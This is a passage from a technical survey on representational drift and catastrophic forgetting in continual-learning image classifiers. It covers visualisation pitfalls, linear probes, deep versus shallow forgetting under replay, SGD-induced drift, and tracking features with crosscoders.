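Classes A and B have not moved between the two checkpoints, but a PCA fitted to the first checkpoint keeps the first and second features, while one fitted to the second checkpoint keeps the third and first, in that order. Class A therefore appears at (3, 0) in the first picture and (0, 3) in the second, an apparent movement of 4.2.

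A PCA fitted to both checkpoints keeps the first and third features, and class A stays at (3, 0). Class C moves from (0, 0) to (0, 4), slightly less than its true movement of 4.5. This picture is also misleading, because C and D start at the same point although their means were 4 apart. Classes that overlap in a projection may still be separate in the full space.

With t-SNE and UMAP the problem is worse, because two fits can place the clusters differently even if the features are identical.

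### Drawing weight vectors and features together

Features differ in length from a head's weight vectors, and they usually also have a large average that the weight vectors don't share. For example, suppose two class means are at (12, 10) and (8, 10), and their weight vectors are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). With suitable bias terms, the head classifies both means correctly, and the weight vectors are perfectly aligned with the means in the sense of neural collapse. But in a plot of the raw numbers, both weight vectors are near the origin, about 13 to 15 units from the classes they represent.

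If we subtract the average class mean from the class means and the average weight vector from the weight vectors, and then scale every vector to length one, both pairs coincide, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Scaling alone would leave the first weight vector 40 degrees from its class mean and the second 129 degrees from its own.

A head that scores by cosine compares its weight vectors directly with the uncentred features, so scaling to length one without centring gives the right picture.

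### Figures from the literature

Some figures show only how the prototypes move. *Variational Prototype Replays for Continual Learning* (2019) traced class means over nine tasks on CIFAR-10. The means appeared to move away from the centre as the network learned more classes. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.44 between how alike two classes look and how alike their prototypes' movements are. The paper calls this high, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

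In 2020, Yu and colleagues drew arrows on a t-SNE plot from each old class's mean after the first task to its mean after the second. The arrows show which mean became which, but their lengths don't measure the drift. For another figure, they avoided projection by training a network with only two features on MNIST. This figure marks each old class's stored mean, its true mean, and the mean estimated by their correction method. Its distances are actual distances in feature space, but ten classes have to share a plane, so the drift may not resemble that of a network with 512 features. The most reliable evidence is a third figure, which plots the distance from each prototype to its true class mean over successive tasks on bird photographs, with one line per class.

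Caccia and colleagues (2022) pictured a task boundary by projecting all the checkpoints together and plotting held-out images. They started all three training methods from the same network, trained on the first task, so differences between the methods' pictures come from what happened after the boundary. Because the pictures show only updates 1, 100 and 400 and the end of the task, they can't show exactly when the old weight vectors left their clusters.

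Lanzillotta and colleagues (December 2025) used PCA to plot two CIFAR-10 classes with 1% of the old images replayed. Several dashed lines separate the stored images perfectly but miss the boundary that would suit the classes as a whole. This illustrates their argument that a few stored images leave the head's boundary largely undetermined. A line on a PCA plot shows only where the boundary crosses the plotted plane. An image's score also depends on the directions PCA removed, so an image can appear on the wrong side of the line and still be classified correctly. Line positions can be compared between panels only if all the panels use the same PCA, which isn't stated in the caption.

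Si and Qin's figure (August 2026) comes closest to the procedure above. They trained a network on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, and passed held-out images from the first task through the checkpoint saved after every task. They stacked the late-layer features from all the checkpoints, used PCA to reduce each feature vector to 512 dimensions, and fitted one UMAP to the combined set. With replay, the old classes stayed in recognisable clusters, but the clusters moved and changed shape.

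The PCA step kept between about 70% and 90% of the variance, depending on the training method. This suggests that PCA was fitted separately for each method. If so, positions can be compared between checkpoints but not between methods. Si and Qin use the UMAP only as an illustration and base their conclusions on cosines, correlations and CKA.

Li and colleagues (November 2026) used t-SNE to plot class means, each joined by a line to its weight vector, at tasks 0, 5, 15 and 25. They interpreted the lengthening lines as growing separation, but t-SNE doesn't preserve these distances. According to the caption, they scaled the features to length one, but it doesn't mention centring, so part of any gap could come from the features' shared average. Their NC₃ curves are better evidence of separation, and not all of them kept rising.

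### A number for each picture

All these figures need a number calculated from the full features, because the projection can hide movement or exaggerate it.

| Picture | Number to print beside it |
|---|---|
| Features on PCA axes | Share of variance on the two axes, and average movement of an image |
| Features in a shared t-SNE or UMAP | Average cosine between an image's old and new features, with CKA for the overall arrangement |
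| Arrows between successive class means | Length of each movement, relative to the class's spread |
| Stored means beside current means | Distance from each stored mean to the oracle mean |
| Weight vectors beside class means | Centred angle for each class |
| Decision boundaries | Accuracy of the head and of a linear probe on held-out images |

### Tools that follow a network through training

#### KnowledgeDrift

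*Visual Analytics on Network Forgetting for Task-Incremental Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowledgeDrift, an interactive tool for finding what a network has forgotten. Its main map shows the network's weights instead of its features. The tool turns each checkpoint's weights into one row, sets the network that had just learned the chosen old task as the origin, and fits one PCA to all the rows, so every checkpoint shares the same axes.

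The tool then takes a grid of points on this plane, turns each back into a full set of weights, and measures that network's loss on the old task. It plots the losses as contour lines, like heights on a map. A path that crosses the lines towards higher loss suggests forgetting. But the checkpoints usually lie somewhat off the plane, so the loss shown at a checkpoint's dot isn't exactly that checkpoint's loss.

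Other views show which wrong classes the forgotten images end up in and how much information about the old classes each filter retains. Another shows a UMAP of the forgotten images, grouped by the filters that seem responsible for the forgetting. The tool makes this UMAP for one checkpoint at a time, so a user can't follow an image's position across checkpoints.

Li, Xu and colleagues evaluated the tool with three case studies and interviews with three continual-learning experts. In one case study, two training methods ended with similar average accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 (84.2% and 83.2%), but the map showed different paths. One method moved to a flatter region of the loss, and the other moved away from the old solution more slowly. The experts liked the map, but two of them needed time to understand the diagram of wrong classes. Two of the views took at least four hours each to compute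 for a ResNet-18. This kind of evaluation shows that experts find the tool useful, but it doesn't show that the tool leads them to correct explanations.

#### M-PHATE, DeepVisualInsight and TimeVis

M-PHATE, which Gigante, Charles and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws the network's hidden units instead of the input images. It builds one graph that links similar units within an epoch and links each unit to itself in other epochs, then lays out the graph so that all epochs appear in the same picture. Gigante and colleagues used it to follow forgetting in sequential training, and found that networks with more varied hidden units generalised better.

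DeepVisualInsight and TimeVis draw the images' features with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each feature vector to two numbers and rebuilds the original from them. Rebuilding lets them colour the whole plane by predicted class, which shows the decision boundaries. DeepVisualInsight processes the checkpoints in order and ties each checkpoint only to the previous one, so small errors can add up over a long run. TimeVis fits a single autoencoder to all the checkpoints, but only after training has finished.

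#### SentryCam

Yang and Dong designed SentryCam to work while the network is still training. It fits each epoch's picture to the current features and to those from earlier epochs, at gaps of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which links the pictures without reprocessing the whole history. The links between epochs use cosine similarity, so they would stay the same if all the feature vectors grew longer but kept their directions.

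Yang and Dong compared the three autoencoder tools on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. SentryCam's pictures appeared after an average delay of about one to six training epochs on the CIFAR datasets and less than one on Food-101. DeepVisualInsight's average delay was 22 to 258 times as long. To test whether the pictures showed movement correctly, they took each image at a given epoch and ranked its positions at other epochs by distance, once in the full features and once in the picture, then compared the rankings. SentryCam did about as well as TimeVis, and both usually did much better than DeepVisualInsight.

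The exception was a ResNet-50 trained on Food-101, where DeepVisualInsight scored higher than SentryCam even though its picture had collapsed into one long streak. A good score for movement therefore doesn't guarantee a readable picture.

Yang and Dong also used SentryCam on a network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones in five tasks, each with new digits. They concluded from the pictures that the network had lost the most detail about the first task. With replay, however, its accuracy was 94.3% on that task and 82.8% on the third, so the task whose cluster looked most damaged was not the one on which the network made the most mistakes.

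## Does drift mean that the old classes have been forgotten?

When the head misclassifies images of an old class, the features may have lost the information that sets the class apart, or they may still hold it in directions that the old head doesn't use. The features can drift far in either case, so the amount of drift doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What a new head can recover

In *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020) trained image classifiers on five tasks of two classes each. They then froze the layers up to a chosen depth, reset the layers above, and retrained those on data from all five tasks. If the frozen layers still held the information needed to recognize the old classes, the retrained network should perform as well as one trained on all the tasks at once. On MNIST it did at every depth, so only the output layer had forgotten.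 On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the frozen layers had forgotten too, the deeper ones more than the shallow ones.

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) argued for testing the features separately from the old heads. If training only shuffled the order of the features, every old head would fail, although the features would still contain the same information. They therefore trained a linear probe on the original data of each old task. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, in task-incremental learning.

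| Training method | Head, after task 1 | Head, after task 10 | Probe, after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| LwF | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7% | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Fine-tuning ends 40 points behind the larger replay buffer when measured with the head, but 11 points behind when measured with the probe. In a shorter experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, probe accuracy on the first task fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, although an earlier study had measured a CKA of just 0.22 at the same layer.

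Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, studied which changes in the features make the old head less accurate. They trained a small convolutional network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a separate head for each. After every task, they rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled the current features to match those recorded just after the network learned the old task, then applied the original head. This recovered about half of the accuracy that a new head could recover. The rest was lost to other changes in how the features were arranged, which still left the classes separable.

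*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also reports a gap between head and probe. In one controlled setting, accuracy fell by 26 points at the head and by 12 at the probe.

### How much of the newly learned information survives?

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that the size of the drop is the wrong thing to compare. A probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already produced useful features. An untrained head can only guess. They therefore divide the loss by the gain. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, $a_1$ the accuracy just after, and $a_2$ the accuracy some tasks later, the *relative forgetting* is

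$$\frac{a_1-a_2}{a_1-a_0}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 70% on a five-class task before the network learns it, 85% just after, and 71% some tasks later. The head scores 20%, 85% and 25% at the same points. The probe loses 14 points and the head loses 60, but each loses more than 90% of the accuracy it gained from training on the task.

Hess and colleagues found this pattern on Split-MiniImagenet. Except for the first few tasks, the features lost nearly all of the accuracy they had gained, just as the heads did. To explain the exceptions, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after task 1, the ordinary network's probe accuracy on that task was 23.4 points higher than the second network's, but by the end of the sequence the lead was 0.1 points. For task 6, the lead shrank from 13.2 points to 1.0. The network could therefore have learned almost everything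 it retained about an old task from the other tasks.

Anthes and colleagues found that probe accuracy on a task jumped when the network trained on it and afterwards stayed above its earlier level, which they took as a sign that the new information had lasted. But training on later tasks can also raise probe accuracy on that task, so the comparison doesn't show where the surviving accuracy came from. Training on the same sequence without that task does show this. Their networks, which they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10, may still have kept more of the new information.

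Hess and colleagues also measured how much this loss reduces accuracy on a task outside the sequence. They saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the combined features of all the copies, which retain what the network learned on earlier tasks. Accuracy on the outside task improved by 27.4% after the first training task, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The combined features form a much longer vector, but the result held when the researchers reduced its dimension.

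The two sides have compatible probe measurements and disagree mostly about the baseline. If the goal is only to classify the old classes correctly, it doesn't matter which task taught the useful features. But if the network is supposed to get better with each task, losing nearly everything specific to the last one is a serious failure, which good accuracy at the head can hide. *Towards More Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* reports that most leading class-incremental methods barely change the representation after it is first learned, and get their accuracy from a well-fitted classifier.

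### Deep and shallow forgetting

Lanzillotta and colleagues name the two losses and measure how each responds to replay. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of the network's own head on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $A^*_{ij}$ the accuracy of a linear probe at the same moment. Then

$$F^{\text{shallow}}_{i\to j}=A_{jj}-A_{ij},\qquad F^{\text{deep}}_{i\to j}=A^*_{jj}-A^*_{ij}.$$

*Shallow forgetting* is the loss of performance at the output, and *deep forgetting* is the loss of linear separability in the features. A logistic regression probe trained on the full data measures this separability, with one probe for all classes when the tasks share a head and one per task when they don't.

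They split each dataset into ten tasks and trained four networks. Two were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, one on CIFAR-100 and the other on Tiny-ImageNet. The other two were pre-trained. One was a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a set of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained each network until further training no longer helped, and drew each batch equally from every task seen so far. They varied the share of old images kept in the buffer from none to nearly all. Besides task- and class-incremental learning, they tested *domain-incremental learning*, where every task uses the same labels for new images.

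A small replay buffer removed most of the deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller in task-incremental learning, and in pre-trained networks deep forgetting was negligible even with very little replay. Three other methods that use a buffer, including Rebuffi and colleagues' iCaRL, also showed the gap.

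A small buffer doesn't always protect the features so well, however. In a variant with four CIFAR-100 tasks and a layer of only ten units before the head, replaying 5% of the old images left these losses, in percentage points:

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

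Ten features leave little room to keep a hundred classes apart, so these figures are probably worse than an ordinary network's.

In class-incremental learning, part of the measured shallow forgetting comes from the growing number of classes. The head chooses among ten classes after the first CIFAR-100 task and among a hundred after the last, so its accuracy on the first task would fall even if nothing had been lost. Hess and colleagues avoid this by always testing within a task's own classes. Deep forgetting is an absolute drop, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining separability comes from training on the old task. The comparison between buffer sizes is safer because the later tasks are the same for every buffer size.

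### Where the old classes go without replay

Suppose a network with three-dimensional features is training on three classes, and the class means have reached the regular arrangement of neural collapse. Measured from their common centre, the means lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this plane the *active subspace* $S$. In general, $S$ contains all linear combinations of the centred means of the classes in the current training data. The head's weight vectors also lie in the plane, so the height of an image's features above it has no effect on the image's scores.

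The height also gets no direct training signal, because the gradient for an image's features, $\sum_c(p_c-y_c)w_c$, is a combination of weight vectors and so lies in the plane. If only a last linear layer is training, old images' features move along the same gradient and keep their height exactly. If every layer is training, the change can have a component outside the plane. The paper's theorem in effect assumes that this component is negligible.

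The researchers then tracked how much of each class mean lay in $S$. Without replay, this part dropped to almost nothing for the old classes soon after each task boundary, as small as for classes the network had not yet met. If the head has no bias terms, it then gives such a class the same average score for every current class, so it has no basis for choosing between them. In this sense, forgotten classes behave like *out-of-distribution* inputs, which the network never learned. Lanzillotta and colleagues treat this equivalence as a hypothesis, and the measurements support it.

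What still distinguishes the old classes from each other is the part of their means outside $S$, like the height above the plane. Weight decay, the L2 penalty on the weights, gradually shrinks it. Let $h_c$ be the part of an old class's mean that lies outside $S$ at the moment when the weight vectors line up with the class means. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight-decay strength $\lambda$, the class's mean $k$ steps later is

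$$(1-\eta\lambda)^k\,h_c.$$

For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the learning rate is $\eta=0.1$ and the weight decay coefficient is $\lambda=0.0001$, so weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 at each step. A task lasts about 15,600 steps (5,000 images in batches of 64, for 200 epochs).

The shrinkage matters because the old classes' features also scatter, and that scatter doesn't shrink at the same rate. The paper measures separability by the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared distance between two class means divided by the total variance of the two classes. Without replay it behaves like

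$$\frac{1}{1+\beta_t/(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the squared length of the current classes' centred means. The exact constants are unknown, so the ratios below set them all to 1 and are only useful for comparison.

| Steps ($k$) | Share of the old mean left | Ratio if $\beta_t=1$ | Ratio if $\beta_t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 15,600 (one task) | 86% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
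| 69,300 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 140,600 (nine tasks) | 25% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The last row is the least realistic, since every new task changes $S$. The formula treats the features as proportional to the weights. In a plain network of $L$ ReLU layers without bias terms, shrinking all the weights would shrink the features about $L$ times as fast as the weights, while the batch normalisation in a ResNet cancels much of the shrinkage. For the vision transformer, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ were both 0.0001, so halving the mean would take 69 million steps, and weight decay can't have mattered.

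Weight decay also has an opposite effect, because it limits the growth of $\beta_t$ and therefore the scatter. This growth may not matter much in practice. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that $\beta_t$ rose with every new group of classes, apparently because new weight vectors start out shorter than the trained ones. When they gave new vectors the same length as the old ones, the growth stopped, but forgetting and accuracy hardly changed.

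The experiments also show less decay over long sequences than the formula suggests. Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained a network on 20 Split-MiniImagenet tasks with plain fine-tuning and found that its probe accuracy on the first task levelled off. The result of Hess and colleagues offers an explanation, since the network relearns the shared features with each new task and the formula has no term for this.

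With replay, the old classes stay in the loss, and part of each class mean stays in $S$. The paper models an old class's features as a mixture, with a share $\pi$ arranged as in neural collapse and the rest out-of-distribution. After long training, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$. The paper claims that even the smallest buffer preserves separability because this ratio is above zero whenever the buffer makes $\pi$ positive. But the ratio can be very small, since $\pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$ falls from 1 at $\pi=0.5$ to 0.012 at $\pi=0.1$. The model doesn't predict what $\pi$ a given buffer produces, so the evidence that small buffers are enough comes from the experiments.

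### Why the head needs a much larger buffer

With a small buffer, the stored images cluster tightly around their class means while the other images of each class remain spread out, as in Larue's experiments. The head can then fit the stored images perfectly with many different boundaries, and the loss does not favour the one that suits the rest of the class.

For example, suppose the stored images of two old classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A head that scores images with the vector (1, 0) and one that uses (1, −1) both give the stored images scores of 1 and −1, and so have the same loss. Suppose also that the other images of each class scatter around the same mean along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. The head with (1, −1) misclassifies about 0.02% of them, because the scatter along the diagonal cancels out in its scores,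 while the head with (1, 0) misclassifies 24%. Weight decay pushes the head towards (1, 0), because it is the shorter vector. A linear probe trained on all the images would find something close to (1, −1), so deep forgetting would be almost zero, but shallow forgetting would be large.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this explanation on Tiny-ImageNet with linear discriminant analysis, which computes a boundary from the class means and a covariance matrix describing the scatter. Accuracy dropped sharply when they kept the true means but replaced the true covariance with one that assumes equal scatter in all directions, as the head with (1, 0) does in the example. It dropped further when they also took the means from the buffer, because stored images lie too far from the common centre. The classifier did worse than the network's own head when both the means and the covariance came from the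 buffer. The covariance estimate remained poor until the buffer held almost all the data.

The same result means that the accuracy of a nearest-class-mean classifier can understate how much class information the features retain, even with oracle means, because the classifier also assumes equal scatter in all directions.

### Movement among equally good solutions

Features can also drift without forgetting. Similarly, neurons' responses can gradually change over weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues propose using "representational drift" only for changes in the representation of a task that leave performance on it unchanged. Changes that alter performance are, in their terms, learning or forgetting. To count as drift, the changes must also accumulate, which excludes noise that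 averages out over time.

On this definition, much of what machine-learning papers call drift would count as forgetting. The definition also needs a fixed way of measuring performance. The fine-tuned network in the first table has forgotten most of task 1 when measured with its head, but much less when measured with the probe. A similar difficulty arises in animals, because their sensory input and behaviour are never exactly the same on two days.

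Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how such drift can arise from ordinary training. Their network multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $U$ to get the features and then by a matrix $W$ to get the output, and learns to reproduce its input. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)\,x = WUx,$$

so the network can rotate its features without changing its output, provided that $W$ turns with them. An L2 penalty on the weights doesn't prevent this, since a rotation leaves their size unchanged. There is therefore a whole surface of equally good solutions.

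Training on one input at a time keeps changing the network slightly, even after it has reached this surface. If a change moves the network off the surface, the loss rises and later steps push the network back, but nothing reverses a change along the surface, because the loss stays the same. The changes along the surface add up to a random walk, in which the typical angle of rotation grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the model, responses to frequent inputs drift more slowly, as do responses to familiar odours in recordings from the smell-processing part of the cortex.

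Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traced much of this noise to parts of the input that the network has learned to filter out. In the simplest case, a one-layer network keeps the $m$ directions in which its $n$-dimensional inputs vary most. If $x_\parallel$ is the part of an input in those directions and $x_\perp$ the rest, the update at a perfect solution is

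$$\Delta W=\eta\,W x_\parallel x_\perp^\top.$$

The update is zero when $x_\perp$ is zero, so the irrelevant part of the input drives the movement. If the relevant directions all have variance 1 and the irrelevant ones variance $\lambda_\perp$, the paper's formula for the rate of rotation between two relevant directions reduces to

$$D=\frac{\eta^3\,(n-m)\,\lambda_\perp^2}{8\,(1-\lambda_\perp)}.$$

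Raising $\lambda_\perp$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes this drift 4.5 times as fast, and doubling the number of irrelevant directions doubles its speed. Halving the learning rate cuts the speed to an eighth. Three other small networks, one of them supervised, also drifted faster when the irrelevant input had more variance or more dimensions.

All these networks keep training on the same data. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite theoretical work on neural networks suggesting that learning new tasks might speed up the drift. They also cite an experiment in which mice that explored new environments showed slower drift in their representation of a familiar one, so the question is open. They see drift as a by-product of a system that both learns and remembers, and don't think it prevents forgetting by itself. They think drift is compatible only with training methods that don't explicitly restrict weight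 changes, which excludes penalties such as EWC's.

### Harmless, repairable or destructive

Drift is harmless if the classifier changes with the features or doesn't depend on the directions that changed. In the two-layer network, $W$ rotates with the features because it keeps receiving the same data. After a task boundary without replay, the old classes' weight vectors get no such correction, so the same rotation would ruin predictions made from them or from stored class means.

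Drift is repairable if the head's accuracy has fallen but a probe's has not. In the first table, the fine-tuned network's head lost 61 points on task 1, and a new head would recover 44 of them. Training a new head requires labelled old images, though, and the probe had all of the task's training data. Davari, Asadi and colleagues tried a repair that needs fewer old images, on a network fine-tuned with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls images of the same class together. After the last task, they computed class means from five images per class and classified by the nearest mean. Accuracy averaged 53.9% over all ten tasks, compared with 54.8% for replaying five images per class throughout training.

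Drift is destructive if the probe fails too. In the fine-tuned network, this accounts for the other 17 points, taking the head's accuracy right after task 1 as the probe's starting value. A more complex classifier might still separate some of these images, but the network's linear head can't. The probe also can't show whether the network retains anything specific to the old task. That requires a comparison with a second network that never saw the task.

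## What happens to individual features when the representation moves?

A linear probe tests the whole representation at once. If its accuracy on old classes falls by ten points, the network may have degraded every feature it used, or it may have lost a few features and kept the rest. Several studies from 2026 track individual features, such as fur or wheels, through a sequence of tasks to try to tell these cases apart.

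Their tools come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Researchers in that field use "feature" for one such pattern. Below, "feature" has that meaning, and "representation" means the whole vector $z=f(x)$.

### Features as directions

The studies assume that a layer encodes each feature as a direction. If $a_i(x)\ge 0$ is how strongly feature $i$ occurs in image $x$, the representation is

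$$z(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

The *feature vector* $\phi_i$ sets the direction and strength of the encoding. If fur has the vector (1, 0) and wheels have (0, 1), a very furry animal might have the representation (2, 0).

Many researchers also assume *superposition*, meaning that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons. The feature vectors then can't all be perpendicular, but this does little harm if most features are absent from most images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating perpendicular feature vectors can cause this without superposition. If the vectors for fur and wheels both turn by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both patterns,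 although there are still only two features for two neurons.

Some researchers now doubt that neurons mix unrelated concepts so heavily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disagrees, having measured how many neurons a language model needs per word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

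If individual neurons are interpretable, researchers could track them directly instead of estimating features with a second model. The account of forgetting below would apply either way, because feature vectors can rotate and shrink even if there are few of them.

### Overlap, fading and misaligned readouts

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (January 2026) trace forgetting to two changes in a feature vector: *rotation*, which changes its direction, and *scaling*, which changes its length. These can do three kinds of harm:

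- *Overlap*: the vector turns towards another feature's vector.
- *Fading*: the vector shrinks.
- *Readout misalignment*: later layers go on reading the feature in the old way after its vector has changed.

Overlap and fading can lower a feature's *allocated capacity*, which measures how far it has a direction to itself:

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}.$$

Two unit vectors at right angles have a capacity of 1 each. At 45 degrees, their dot product is 0.71 and each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.5)=0.67$.

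A later layer reads feature $i$ with a *readout vector* $r$, chosen so that $r^\top z$ is close to $a_i$. In the table, $r=(1,0)$ is the readout for feature 1 and stays fixed while the feature vectors change. A perfect reading is 1 when only feature 1 is present and 0 when only feature 2 is present.

| Change | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Capacities | Reading, feature 1 only | Reading, feature 2 only |
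|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Overlap and fading | (0.5, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 and 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Fading alone | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both vectors turn by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 | −1 |

Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't recover lost capacity, whereas a new readout can correct a pure misalignment. Their claim about lost capacity is too strong for the second row, where the readout (1, −1) gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, cancelling the overlap exactly. The only drawback of this readout is that it's longer, which amplifies any noise. The damage becomes permanent if the two feature vectors coincide or one of them becomes zero. If there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can cancel all the overlap.

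### A model in which the features are known

To see which tasks cause the damage, Masip and colleagues analyse a *feature-reader model*. Its inputs are the feature activations $a_i(x)$ themselves. It encodes them with the feature vectors and reads the result with one vector $w$ for the task, so its output is $\hat y=w^\top z$. During a new task B, gradient descent on the squared error changes each feature vector by

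$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_B\bigl[(\hat y-y)\,a_i\bigr]\;w_B.$$

Each vector therefore moves along the new task's readout, by an amount that depends on the average product of the prediction error and the feature's activation $a_i$. This average splits into two parts. One is the feature's *contribution* $\beta_i=\mathbb{E}_B[y\,a_i]$, which measures how well it predicts the answer. The other, $\mathbb{E}_B[\hat y\,a_i]$, grows when the feature co-occurs with others that the readout already relies on.

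The best case is a new task that uses entirely different features. Then $a_i$ is zero on all the new data, so the old feature vectors don't move, although weight decay can still shrink them.

The worst case is a shared feature that changes its meaning. Suppose a feature is always present at strength 1, with the vector (1, 0), and the old readout is (1, 0), so the old output is 1. The new readout starts at (0.5, 0.5) and gives 0.5. After one step of size 0.5, the old output depends on what the feature means in the new task:

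| Correct new answer | New feature vector | Old output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same meaning) | (1.13, 0.13) | 1.13 |
| 0 (no meaning) | (0.88, −0.13) | 0.88 |
| −1 (opposite meaning) | (0.63, −0.38) | 0.63 |

More readouts make the problem worse. A feature vector is free of pressure from a readout only if the two are perpendicular, and $p$ readouts in $m$ dimensions can leave as few as $m-p$ dimensions free. With a shared head, the weight vectors of the old classes also push on the features, and this is the same push that moves old features at task boundaries.

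#### Testing the prediction

Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in a row, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five readouts per task. Each feature was absent from 90% of the examples. Forgetting was far worse when all features occurred in every task than when each task had its own features. But when all features occurred in every task, the old features had no meaning in the new task, so the experiment tests the middle row of the table, not the case where a feature has opposite meanings in the two tasks.

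A second experiment directly varied what the features meant. With all features shared, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average proportion of 0.21 when the features kept their meaning, 0.36 when the old ones became uninformative, and 0.33 when their meaning reversed. The paper suggests that uninformative features fare worst because nothing in the new task helps to maintain them. However, the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is small, and a single step of the model predicts the opposite order.

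When the features kept their meaning, a new linear probe recovered almost all of the 0.21 loss. The feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so the old readouts gave answers that were too large. When the meanings reversed, the vectors also grew and capacity rose, but a loss of 0.16 remained with the new probe. The vectors had moved relative to one another in ways that disrupted the cancellation between them. The capacity formula doesn't detect this because it ignores the signs of the overlaps.

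Adding linear layers to the encoder did more damage. It almost destroyed the features' capacity when all tasks shared features, and caused some forgetting even when they shared none, because the best case depends on training each feature vector directly. In a two-layer encoder, a feature's vector is $W_2$ times its column of $W_1$. If a feature is missing from the new task, training doesn't change its column, but it still changes $W_2$, which every feature passes through. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is the most likely result, because a single layer can shrink a feature, whereas keeping its direction takes coordination between all the layers.

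### Tracking features in a vision transformer

In a real network nobody knows the features beforehand. Researchers estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that turns a representation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the representation from that list:

$$u=g(Ez+b),\qquad \hat z=Du+b'.$$

The function $g$ removes negative or small entries. Each entry $u_i$, called a *latent*, estimates how strongly one feature occurs. The matching column of $D$, called the *decoder vector*, estimates that feature's vector. The columns of $D$ together form the *dictionary*.

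A *crosscoder* tracks features across checkpoints by computing one shared list $u$ from the representations of all the checkpoints and giving each checkpoint its own decoder vectors. A latent's decoder vector can then change in length and direction from one checkpoint to the next while the latent stays the same. Fitting a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint instead requires matching latents across autoencoders. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that this matching is error-prone because each autoencoder numbers its latents differently and may learn partly different features.

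Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10 with a separate head for each task, over four random seeds. They fitted a crosscoder with 192 latents to the networks saved after each task, keeping the six largest latents for each input. For each task they followed the five most important features, defining importance as the contribution $\beta_i$ times the head's reliance $w^\top\phi_i$. Some of the most important features in the first task seemed to be backgrounds, such as asphalt or grass, which also occur in later tasks.

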